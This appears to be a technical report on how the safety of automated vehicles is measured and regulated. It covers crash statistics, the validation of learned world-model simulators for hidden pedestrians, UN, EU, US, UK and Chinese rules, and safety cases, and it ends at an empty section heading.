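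Targeted tests can bound the rate of a rare type of crash with far less driving than road testing requires. Suppose a child runs out close to one of the fleet's cars once every 100,000 miles. If 300 track tests without a failure bound the failure rate at 1%, the fleet should hit such a child no more than once in ten million miles. Showing the same thing by road driving alone would take 30 million miles without hitting one. This comparison holds only if the dummies, vans and approaches used on the track are a fair sample of the children, vans and approaches on the street.

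### Crash rates for a whole fleet

Once a fleet has driven far enough, the developer can compare its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers. The comparison has to match the type of road, because a fleet that stays on slow city streets should not get credit for avoiding high-speed rural crashes. It also has to match the severity of the crash. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so including them would make an automated fleet look worse than it is if the company reports all of its own.

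Waymo publishes the data it uses to compare its cars with human drivers. According to the release notes (Waymo, 2025), the files list the miles driven without a human driver in each location, individual crashes with their federal report numbers, and crash counts compared with human benchmarks. The September 2025 release covers crashes up to June of that year. Outsiders can use the report numbers to check which crashes Waymo counted, but they also need to check how it calculated the human crash rate. Federal reporting rules changed in mid-June 2025, so a change in the number of reports after that date may not mean the cars drove differently.

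A vehicle's change in speed is a poor measure of how severe a crash is for a pedestrian. One of Waymo's charts shows how many crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. The company rightly leaves pedestrians and cyclists out of that chart, because a two-tonne car that hits a 30-kilogram child at 20 mph loses only about 0.3 mph from the impact itself.

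A short record without injuries is weak evidence that a driving system is safer than human drivers. Victor, Kusano and colleagues, in *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, reported no injuries in Waymo's first million miles without a human driver. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper bound on the rate is then three injury crashes per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate of one police-reported collision per half-million miles for American drivers. About 28% of such collisions injure someone, which gives about 0.56 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have a 57% chance (e^(−0.56)) of completing a million miles without an injury crash. Waymo would have needed about 5.4 million injury-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below this national figure, and even that comparison would not account for differences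 between the roads Waymo used and roads nationwide.

Over longer distances, the average becomes good evidence about total harm. It includes failures that no engineer anticipated, which test scenarios cannot cover. But it is weak evidence about any particular rare failure. Suppose a fleet has 20 injury crashes in 100 million miles, where human drivers at the national rate would have had 56. A software fault then makes the cars lose track of pedestrians who are hidden from view, causing one additional injury crash every 50 million miles. The expected total rises from 20 to 22, but chance alone commonly moves the total by four or five in either direction. The fleet would still look much safer than human drivers, and nobody could detect the fault from the total.

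Injury statistics miss some failures. NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's software recall stopped its cars from passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents came after the date by which Waymo said it had installed the fix in every car. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so a crash rate would not have shown whether the fix worked.

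A case in San Francisco in late 2025 came closer to a failure of object permanence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), video showed a cat under a stationary Waymo for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to coax it out. The car then pulled away and killed the cat. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed something was wrong. The public account does not establish whether the sensors ever detected the cat, but a small child could be in the same position, and a count of injured people would leave this incident out.

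To measure such a failure, a developer has to count the opportunities for it as well as the injuries. For hidden pedestrians, the developer would record each time someone disappears from view near the car's path, whether the software keeps tracking them, how fast the car approaches and how much room remains when they reappear. The fleet would collect thousands of these records for every collision, so engineers could look for lost tracks and excessive speeds before anyone is hurt.

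## Checking whether learned simulators obey the physics being tested

A learned simulator, also called a world model, uses patterns in video or driving data to generate what would happen next. It has no written rule that a child behind a van still exists or that a pan falls when it loses its support, so a developer who tests a car or robot inside a learned simulator also has to test the simulator.

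### How a learned simulator generates a test scene

In February, Waymo (2026) announced its World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can start from a recorded drive, a dashcam video or a written description. They can add road users, change the weather or send the car along a different route, and the model generates the camera images and laser returns for that drive. When engineers alter a recorded drive, the model can supply views that the recording lacks, but it invents whatever it shows behind a parked van.

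Waymo's simulated examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture, and a vehicle with furniture balanced on its roof. Nobody could stage these often enough to test a car on them. The flooded street is a useful test only if the water has a realistic depth, and the loaded vehicle only if the furniture slides when the vehicle brakes hard. Waymo's announcement gives no figures comparing the simulator with real drives.

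Google DeepMind has published more evidence for robots. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted the video generator Veo 2 to simulate a two-armed robot at a table. A test runs as follows:

1. The software combines the images from the robot's four cameras into one frame.
2. The policy receives the frame and an instruction, and outputs one second of movements.
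3. Veo generates the images that the cameras would record during those movements.
4. The policy receives the new images, and the process repeats until eight seconds have passed.
5. People watch the video and mark the run as a success or a failure.

The team creates an unfamiliar scene by editing the overhead image with a written request, such as one to add a pink brush. A second version of Veo then generates the other three views. This lets the team create scenes with scissors on a laptop, or a person's hand beside a block, without risking injury.

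### False passes and false failures

If the simulator removes a child hidden behind a van, the car can drive past at full speed and pass the test. A robot can likewise pass after pulling a baking tin out from under a pan if the simulator leaves the pan in mid-air. Simulator errors can also make a good system fail. In one video from the Veo simulator, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. If an object appeared like that just in front of a car, no software could avoid it.

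False passes are the greater danger, and they may occur in the same scenes where the car is unsafe. Suppose a car hits one hidden child in 50, always after she has been out of sight for more than two seconds. If the simulator removes people who have been out of sight for two seconds, the car will never hit a hidden child in simulation, however many runs the developer adds.

Automated grading doesn't solve this. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the Waymo Critic, an AI system that looks for unsafe, unlawful or uncomfortable driving on the road and in simulation. A grader of this kind could approve a run in which the child had vanished, because driving past an empty pavement is not a mistake. Someone has to check the scene separately from the driving.

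Developers can reduce the risk by using conventional software to track the objects. In the closed-loop tests in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), separate programs handle traffic and physics, and the learned model generates only what the sensors would receive. The child remains in the traffic program's record even if the images leave her out, and software can compare the images with the record. The Veo simulator works from images and robot positions, so it has no such record to check against.

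### Agreement with real trials

Choromanski and colleagues compared their simulator with more than 1,600 real trials. For familiar scenes, they tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

They then changed the background, added small or large soft toys, or asked for an unfamiliar object, and built matching scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce performance the most and the toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, although it is based on only a handful of conditions.

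The team also searched for unsafe behaviour in simulation, where the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block and closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The real robot did the same when the team recreated the scenes with props. The simulator can therefore find real hazards, but these tests don't show how many it misses. To estimate that, the team would also have to recreate scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

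Other simulators differ in whether they make tasks too hard or too easy. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that learned simulators underestimated robot policies until the team trained one further on data from the real tasks. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both simulators made the tasks easier than in reality, and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. A developer therefore can't rely on a learned simulator to avoid overestimating how well a policy performs.

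The error can also depend on how good the policy is. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two learned simulators with a physics-based one. The weaker one underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, while PrimeSim stayed within 7 points for all eight policies. Neither comparison involved a real robot.

Like a physics-based simulator, a learned simulator can rank policies correctly even when none of them is safe. A simulator that overstated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points could still rank them perfectly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a simulator should reproduce the real ranking, success rates and pattern of risk, but its main measure is agreement between simulated and real success.

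For driving, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares failures in a learned simulator with failures in real cars. Six versions of a driving model ranked in the same order in both, for hazardous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations had magnitudes of 0.88 for lane changes and 0.84 for late braking. The paper reports them as negative, presumably because one score rises as the other falls. With only six versions, the true magnitude for late braking could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. Both faults are common in driving, so the result does not show that the simulator handles hidden pedestrians correctly.

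### Can a model recognise an impossible event?

IntPhys, the violation-of-expectation test based on the infant experiments, checks whether a model can tell possible videos from impossible ones. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version, with 1,416 videos that feature realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that go out of view. The videos cover four principles: objects persist, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another.

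Each scene has four videos. In one example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. The ball can change course only if the brick is there and roll straight on only if it isn't, so a model can't succeed by learning that one kind of movement is always wrong.

Three people rated the plausibility of each video on its own, and the majority was right for 96.4% of videos in the main set and 92.4% in a held-out set. Bordes and colleagues asked models that answer questions about video whether each event was plausible. For models that predict video, they measured surprise by prediction error, assuming that an impossible event would be harder to predict.

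*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) and *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal data of video models. *GEOPHYS* (2026) combined several models. Guessing would score 50% in every row of the table.

| Who or what judged | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Bordes and colleagues | 96.4% (held-out set: 92.4%) |
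| V-JEPA 2, from its prediction error | Bordes and colleagues | 57.5% (held-out set: 56.4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, by answering a question | Bordes and colleagues | 55.6% (held-out set: 56.1%) |
| Classifier using V-JEPA 2's internal data | Hristov and colleagues | 57.9% |
| Classifiers using several video models | *The Invisible Hand of Physics* | about 55–68% |
| Combined models, choosing within a pair | *GEOPHYS* | 93.3% |

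The last score is not comparable with the human one because the combined models only had to choose the impossible video from a matched pair, whereas people judged each video alone. A developer checking a simulated drive would also have no matched video to compare it with. GEOPHYS combines its models by majority vote or by an "OR" rule. If the score came from a rule that gave credit whenever any model was right, four models guessing at random would reach 94% (1 − 0.5⁴).

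Prediction error may not measure surprise at all. Hristov and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, with a simulated ball that fell towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

| Surface | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling | Higher prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible | Ball stops |
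| Opening | Impossible | Possible | Ball stops |

The error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not anything supported it. A single error limit, set to flag impossible events, flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform. A developer who used this error to screen a simulator for floating stacks would reject many correct scenes. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes also checking whether the error rises at the place and time of the impossible event.

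*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested persistence more directly. The team hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2 and compared the model's prediction for the hidden area with two versions of the scene, one with the ball and one without it. In 92% of scenes, the prediction just after the ball disappeared was closer to the version with the ball. About 0.3 seconds later, that share had fallen to zero. When the team also hid most of the rest of the image, one variant of the model kept predicting the ball for up to 1.1 seconds, which is still shorter than the 3.6 seconds the pedestrian in the earlier example spends behind the van.

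The same model had scored 84.2% on the original IntPhys test. After extra training on balls in boxes, it correctly predicted that a ball was still inside a closed box, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But training without boxes also raised the score. A high score on a violation-of-expectation test is therefore weak evidence that a simulator will keep a hidden child in the scene.

### Can it generate a correct one?

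Recognising an impossible event and generating a possible one are different abilities. In every scene Xie and Alanwar tested, the part of V-JEPA 2 that processes images registered whether a visible ball was present, but the part that makes predictions soon left out the hidden ball. A simulator may therefore generate an incorrect scene even when it contains the correct information.

Physics-IQ, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), tests how well a model can continue a real video. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) describes and corrects the benchmark. Physics-IQ contains 66 physical experiments, such as falling dominoes, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives the start of a recording, or just one image from it, along with a written description, and generates the next five seconds. Software then compares where,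 when and how strongly things move in the generated video and the real recording.

Physics-IQ has no human score, and its upper limit is how closely two real takes of the same experiment match, since even these differ slightly. A generated video can follow the laws of physics and still score badly if the outcome depends on something the description left out. Rädsch and colleagues found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. One model was supposed to show a rubber duck standing still but generated a hand touching it.

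The corrections changed the ranking of six models. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5, and was followed by Cosmos3-N, Sora 2 and P-Video. Four of the 15 pairs of models changed order. A developer who had picked a simulator by its original Physics-IQ score might have picked a different one a few months later.

Unlike Physics-IQ, newer tests focus on hidden objects. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a test in which a generated video had to show a screen covering three objects and then revealing them unchanged. The video generator Seedance 2.5 drew the screen over an empty part of the scene, left the objects in view, and made all three suddenly appear when the screen moved away. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tests whether water keeps pouring or ice keeps melting while the camera points elsewhere, and reports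 that current models have trouble with this.

Developers of driving simulators have started to include road users who disappear and then return. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) uses 350 long clips, some with extended disappearances. Its scores cover image quality, whether objects keep their identity, and whether a vision-language model rates the scene as plausible. None of these directly measures whether a pedestrian reappears in the right place at the right time.

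### A procedure for validating a learned simulator

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, by Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), proposes five levels of evidence for a learned simulator. They argue that existing methods for approving safety-critical simulators assume the simulator is built on known physics. The last column of the table applies each level to the case of the hidden child.

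| Level | What the developer must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks coherent | The van and street stay stable |
| L1 | Different actions have different results | If the car brakes earlier, it is further back when the child appears |
| L2 | The simulator has a stated valid range and time limit, and rejects anything outside them | City streets in daylight, with people hidden for up to four seconds |
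| L3 | Failures can be traced to the simulator or the system under test | Records show whether the child vanished from the scene or from the car's tracks |
| L4 | Results match real ones within the valid range | Software that hits the dummy more often on a track also does so in simulation |

Under the proposed levels, only a simulator that reaches L4 provides evidence of safety, and only within its stated range. In tests of two driving simulators on the lower levels, the one with better-looking video followed the car's actions less accurately, so a developer who chose by appearance would have picked the worse one for closed-loop tests. Nobody has yet established that the levels are sufficient.

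Validation can start with a replay of known events. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave a driving planner real images and the simulator's versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. The results are close, but the planner replans every 0.53 seconds in simulation, so a 1% disagreement would mean one different decision about every 53 seconds. The developer has to check whether those different decisions occur mostly near hazards.

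A harder test is to recreate crashes and other real incidents in the simulator. In Austin, a Waymo car drove on after traffic hid a police officer. Waymo could run the same software in a simulation of that scene and check whether the car drives on again and whether the officer is still there once the traffic has passed. The developer should keep some events out of the simulator's training data, because a simulator trained on them may only reproduce the recordings.

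The next step is to compare the simulator's failure rates and rankings with those from physical trials. The trials should include weak versions of the software as well as good ones, because if every version is safe, a simulator that passes everything looks accurate. They should also include actions that are rare in the training data. Oefinger and colleagues note that driving recordings mostly contain what ordinary drivers do, so the simulator has to extrapolate when a car brakes unusually hard or takes an unusual path. Using more scenes also helps, and *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its results agreed better with a real-world ranking of eight robot policies as the number of trials increased.

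Persistence and support need their own tests. For persistence, the developer can place a simulated child behind a van, vary how long she stays hidden, and count how often she reappears at the right place and time. Some runs should have nobody behind the van, to check whether the simulator produces a person who was never there. For support, the developer can remove an object from a pile in scenes where the rest should fall and in an equal number of similar scenes where it should stand. A simulator that always makes the pile fall, or always leaves it standing, would get half of them wrong.

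These tests also limit what collision-free simulated drives can establish. If the child reappears correctly in all 300 persistence runs, the simulator may still get this wrong in up to 1% of runs, by the 3/*n* rule, and those could be the runs in which the car would have hit her. Even a million simulated drives without a collision would then not show that the car's true failure rate is below 1%.

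Finally, the developer has to limit conclusions to the conditions and the simulator version that the trials covered. Choromanski and colleagues report results for eight-second tasks at a table, and say that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. If the trials covered people hidden for up to two seconds, they don't cover the pedestrian who spends 3.6 seconds behind a van, and the developer needs a track test or a conventional simulator for that case. Rädsch and colleagues found that Sora 2 performed notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a developer who rents a model from another company has to repeat the checks when the model changes.

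## Meeting the rules for automated vehicles

In Europe, an authority has to approve an automated car before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly intervenes once the cars are on the road. Under either system, someone outside the company eventually has to judge whether the car drives safely around people its sensors cannot see.

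### The UN rules and when they take effect

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The forum voted twice on identical requirements because two treaties with different members cover vehicle rules, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty, which includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual acceptance of approvals.

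The United Nations (2026) officially notified treaty members of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation takes effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object. AFP counted 62 members, so 13 would have to object. A member can also accept the regulation but delay applying it. The secretary of the working party behind the rules also told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly one month after the vote.

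GTR No. 26 has no equivalent date. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a GTR is established when the Forum votes for it. Each member then starts its own process for adopting all or part of it into national law, or explains in writing why it cannot. The Forum established GTR No. 26 in June, but it binds manufacturers only in countries that have written it into law.

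The Forum has not yet adopted the guidance on interpreting the rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle-rule documents, gives March 2027 as the date for a possible vote in *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The first manufacturers to apply under Regulation No. 185 may therefore have to do so before the authorities agree on what evidence is sufficient.

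### What the UN rules require for a hidden child

The rules require an automated driving system (ADS) to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft global technical regulation (GTR) also stated that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States. Both requirements apply when a child is behind a parked van, but neither specifies a speed for passing the van.

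The Alliance objects that an absolute ban on causing collisions makes no allowance for blocked sensors, stopping distances and unpredictable road users. Blocked views and stopping distances are weak grounds for objecting, because the car can measure both before it reaches the van and slow down. It is harder to decide what counts as causing a collision. With 1.5 metres of clearance, a car that passes a van at 30 km/h could hit a running child at up to 21 km/h. Assessors might disagree about whether the child or the car's speed caused the collision. The Alliance notes that a footnote in the draft acknowledges that causation is complex.

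A manufacturer also has to show that it considered foreseeable hazards. Regulators audit its scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Annex 5 lists the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, according to a report of the drafting talks in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). An auditor could use such a list to ask the manufacturer where pedestrians might come from. After the Santa Monica collision, a manufacturer could hardly argue that a child getting out of a queuing car is unforeseeable.

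Simulators and other test environments have to meet credibility criteria. The Alliance complains that the criteria cover the qualifications of the staff who run the simulation but set no benchmark for how much validation is enough. A useful credibility file for a learned simulator would include the persistence tests described in the previous section.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, notes in its comments on the draft that authorities can also run confirmatory tests. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car never hits a child at more than 10 km/h when it has 1.5 metres of clearance. The authority could pull a dummy from behind a van and measure the contact speed. A contact speed of 15 km/h in any run would disprove the claim, though ten runs within the limit would not be enough to prove it.

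The draft also required the car to remain stationary after a crash unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directed it to move. This rule would have prevented the dragging in the Cruise crash. The Alliance replies that such agents may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. Such delays are a reason to plan how someone can safely authorise a move, but not to let the car decide alone after it has hit a person.

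### Reports from cars in service

Manufacturers still have duties after approval. According to Consumer Reports, the draft required them to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and report broader trends periodically. The Alliance considers the thresholds too broad because they include any injury that needs medical attention and any damage that leads to a tow.

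Cars must also store data that investigators can use. A proposed amendment in May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would set image recording to run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. That would cover both the 3.6 seconds that a pedestrian spends behind a five-metre van and the 5.6 seconds between the first radar detection and the impact in Tempe. But images show only what was in view, so an investigator also needs the software's list of tracked objects to find out whether it stopped tracking the pedestrian.

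Regulators would like measures that warn of danger before anyone is hurt. The European Commission examined two possible ones on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes recorded in ordinary driving, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the object ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision if nothing changed scored 0.832. The first score means that distance would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

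Neither measure would flag a car for passing a van too fast when nobody steps out, because there is no detected object to measure from. To account for hidden pedestrians, the manufacturer would need to record the car's speed and clearance at each blind spot, whether or not a child appeared.

The drafters are already working on gaps in the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a British paper, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment, and some assessments have no matching requirement. Japan has asked whether end-to-end driving models need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce after a crash. Final draft amendments are due in January 2029, according to a separate GlobalAutoRegs summary.

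### A safety case for hidden pedestrians

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the UN rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. The manufacturer starts with a claim, divides it into smaller, checkable claims, and attaches evidence to each. It then has to state what could still make the claim false.

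Suppose a developer claims that its fleet, driving on city streets in daylight, will hit a child who runs out from a blind spot at most once every ten million miles. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs out close to a car once every 100,000 miles | Recordings from the fleet | The rate may be higher near a new school |
| The car obeys the clearance rule at blind spots | Logged speeds and clearances | A child may run faster than the assumed 3 m/s |
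| The software keeps tracking people while they are hidden | Comparison with a roadside camera | People may stop or turn back out of sight |
| The car hits at most 1% of children who run out | 300 track tests without contact | Every test used a parked van |
| The simulator handles hidden children correctly | Persistence tests and matching track trials | People may stay hidden longer than in the trials |

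The first and fourth claims together give the main figure (1% of one child per 100,000 miles). The second and third explain why the car should also be safe in places where nobody tested it. The fifth matters if the developer relies on simulation to cover more variations than the track can.

The largest doubt is about the parked vans. Suppose one child in ten comes out from a queue of cars instead. The track tests provide no evidence about those children, so a cautious assessor might assume that the car hits all of them. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1% to 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%, or about one child hit every 900,000 miles.

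The developer could run another 300 tests with queuing cars, keep the fleet away from streets where queues form outside schools, or make a weaker claim. If there are no failures in the extra tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for each group. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so a careful safety case would also state that the developer can have only about 90% confidence that both hold.

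Two standards help developers build this argument. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera that is working correctly can fail to detect a child hidden behind a parked van. The older ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed sensor or a memory error, so a car could comply with it fully and still drive past the van too fast.

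ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios through design, for example by lowering the car's speed. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, as Waymo did when it reviewed simulated collisions after test drivers took over.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It lists hazards and design problems that the developer must either address or give a reason for not addressing, and it requires an independent assessment. It also calls for indicators that show whether each claim still holds once the product is in use. For the clearance rule, one indicator could be the share of parked vans that the car passes faster than the rule allows. Neither standard sets a maximum speed beside a van or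 an acceptable number of collisions, so a developer can follow both and still choose a poor limit.

### Fixed tests with a pedestrian

Several official tests set speeds and pass marks, but most apply to driver assistance rather than to an ADS. Under the UN rules on driver assistance (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), a driver using assistance must still supervise the car. Only an ADS may let the driver disengage from driving, because only an ADS can handle every situation reasonably expected within its operational design domain.

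Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that gives new cars star ratings, tests automatic emergency braking in a scenario close to the example of the child behind a van. A child dummy runs out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h, on course to meet the middle of the car's front. The car approaches at up to 60 km/h. Under the scoring rules before Euro NCAP's 2026 overhaul, a car could earn points in the runs above 40 km/h if it slowed by at least 20 km/h. A car that approached at 60 km/h could therefore earn points even if it hit the dummy at 40 km/h.

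The dummy's speed has a large effect on the result. Suppose a passing car is 1.8 metres wide and its side is one metre from the parked cars. The dummy is then visible for 1.9 metres before it reaches the middle of the passing car's path. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the car can stop in time from speeds up to those below.

| Dummy's speed | Time in view before impact | Highest speed that avoids contact |
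|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 1.37 s | 59 km/h |
| 8 km/h | 0.86 s | 33 km/h |
| 10.8 km/h (3 m/s) | 0.63 s | 22 km/h |

A car that passes this test at 50 km/h may have excellent brakes and sensors, but it would still hit a child who ran at twice the dummy's speed. The test team also sets the approach speed, so the test measures how the car reacts once the child appears, but not whether a cautious ADS would have slowed down beforehand.

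UN Regulation No. 157 applies to a narrow kind of ADS, one that keeps a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while a driver stays ready to take over. The regulation's original version, which allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, required the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who was crossing at up to 5 km/h. This requirement applies only when nothing blocks the car's view of the pedestrian. It does not cover someone who steps out from behind a broken-down lorry, even though people do get out of vehicles on motorways.

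Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers of fully automated vehicles must meet performance requirements, pass tests, and provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. According to the regulation's introduction on EUR-Lex, the documents are needed because these systems are complex. The European Commission revised the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*.

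| Rule | Applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP child test | Driver assistance | Brake for a child from behind parked cars, with partial credit for slowing |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | ADS on motorways, with a driver in reserve | Avoid an unobstructed pedestrian |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | ADS in fully automated vehicles | Pass tests and document the absence of unreasonable risk |
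| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | ADS | Match a competent and careful driver, mainly as argued in a safety case |

Test authorities continue to add fixed tests for driver assistance. In November 2026, a UN group on emergency braking agreed to prioritize tests with pedestrians at night, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary. The new requirements would take effect in September 2028, and manufacturers would have two or three more years to adapt.

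### The United States after a car is on the road

An ADS does not have to pass a federal driving test before it goes on public roads. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA can investigate if it suspects a defect. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026) lists safety standards, exemptions, defect work and research as the federal government's tools, and describes oversight as shared with the states.

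The law defines motor vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk. NHTSA can therefore treat a vehicle's tendency to pass school queues too fast as a defect, even though no rule sets a speed for passing them. It opened its Santa Monica inquiry five days after the collision, although the girl had only minor injuries. This approach is weak because the agency usually learns of dangerous behavior from an incident.

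NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* requires companies to report certain crashes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency sought approval to reinstate this collection of reports with changes. Consumer Reports wants the reports to show whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether a system failed and whether a remote worker was assisting. It also wants companies to report miles driven, since a crash count means little without the distance the fleet travelled. The Alliance wants any new federal reports to match the existing ones so that companies don't send the same information twice.

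These requests are compatible, but neither would help much with near misses. If a car loses track of a pedestrian behind a van and she happens to wait, there is no crash to report. A report can also leave out the cause of a crash, as Waymo's May report on the Austin collision did.

Federal rule-making is moving slowly. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposed chapters include safety cases, behavioural competencies, testing methods and behaviour after a crash. The United States voted for GTR No. 26, so it is expected to start incorporating it into national rules. The Alliance supported the GTR's adoption but argues that American safety standards need objective, measurable terms, unlike "competent and careful".

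California has more power over automated cars before they enter service, because companies need permits from its motor vehicle department to test or deploy them. The department has used its control over permits to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road and to bar Waymo from freeways. It started rewriting its permit rules in 2025 and proposed allowing heavy trucks. Since July 2026, state law has also allowed police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

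### Checking whether a recall worked

Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Waymo said it had already installed the new software in every affected car by 17 November 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy works, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave.

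The car failed to follow a traffic rule, which is different from failing at physical reasoning. It could detect the bus, track it correctly and avoid hitting it, and still break the law. The rule does protect against a physical hazard, though, because a bus can hide a child about to cross in front of it.

Incidents after the fix show that it was incomplete, but their share of the total doesn't show whether it helped. Suppose there were four incidents in the two months before an update and 12 in the year after it. Three-quarters of the incidents came after the update, yet the monthly rate fell from two to one. If the fleet had also doubled, the rate per car would have fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. NHTSA therefore needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

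Before releasing a fix like this, a developer could run the new software in simulated versions of every known incident, then vary the bus's position, the lighting and the other traffic. After release, it could count and review every encounter with a stopped bus. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Cameras on the buses provide a check that does not depend on the car detecting its own violations. The developer should repeat the simulated tests with each later release, because new software can bring back an old fault.

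A fix to how cars handle hidden pedestrians would be harder to check than one for stopped school buses. People outside the company can count encounters with a stopped bus from video because it is large and has flashing lights, but they can't easily count how often a car lost track of a pedestrian behind a van.

### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard to the UN rules. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. A company must take responsibility for how each approved vehicle drives. Withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime, which would matter in a case like Cruise's. The government says it plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. In *UN automated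 driving regulation*, written for the law firm Shoosmiths, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help prepare the UK for these vehicles.

China's representative told the UN working party in January that the country's national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds "more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China is not a party to the 1958 treaty, so approval under Regulation No. 185 does not give a manufacturer access to the Chinese market.

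### Safety cases or fixed pass marks

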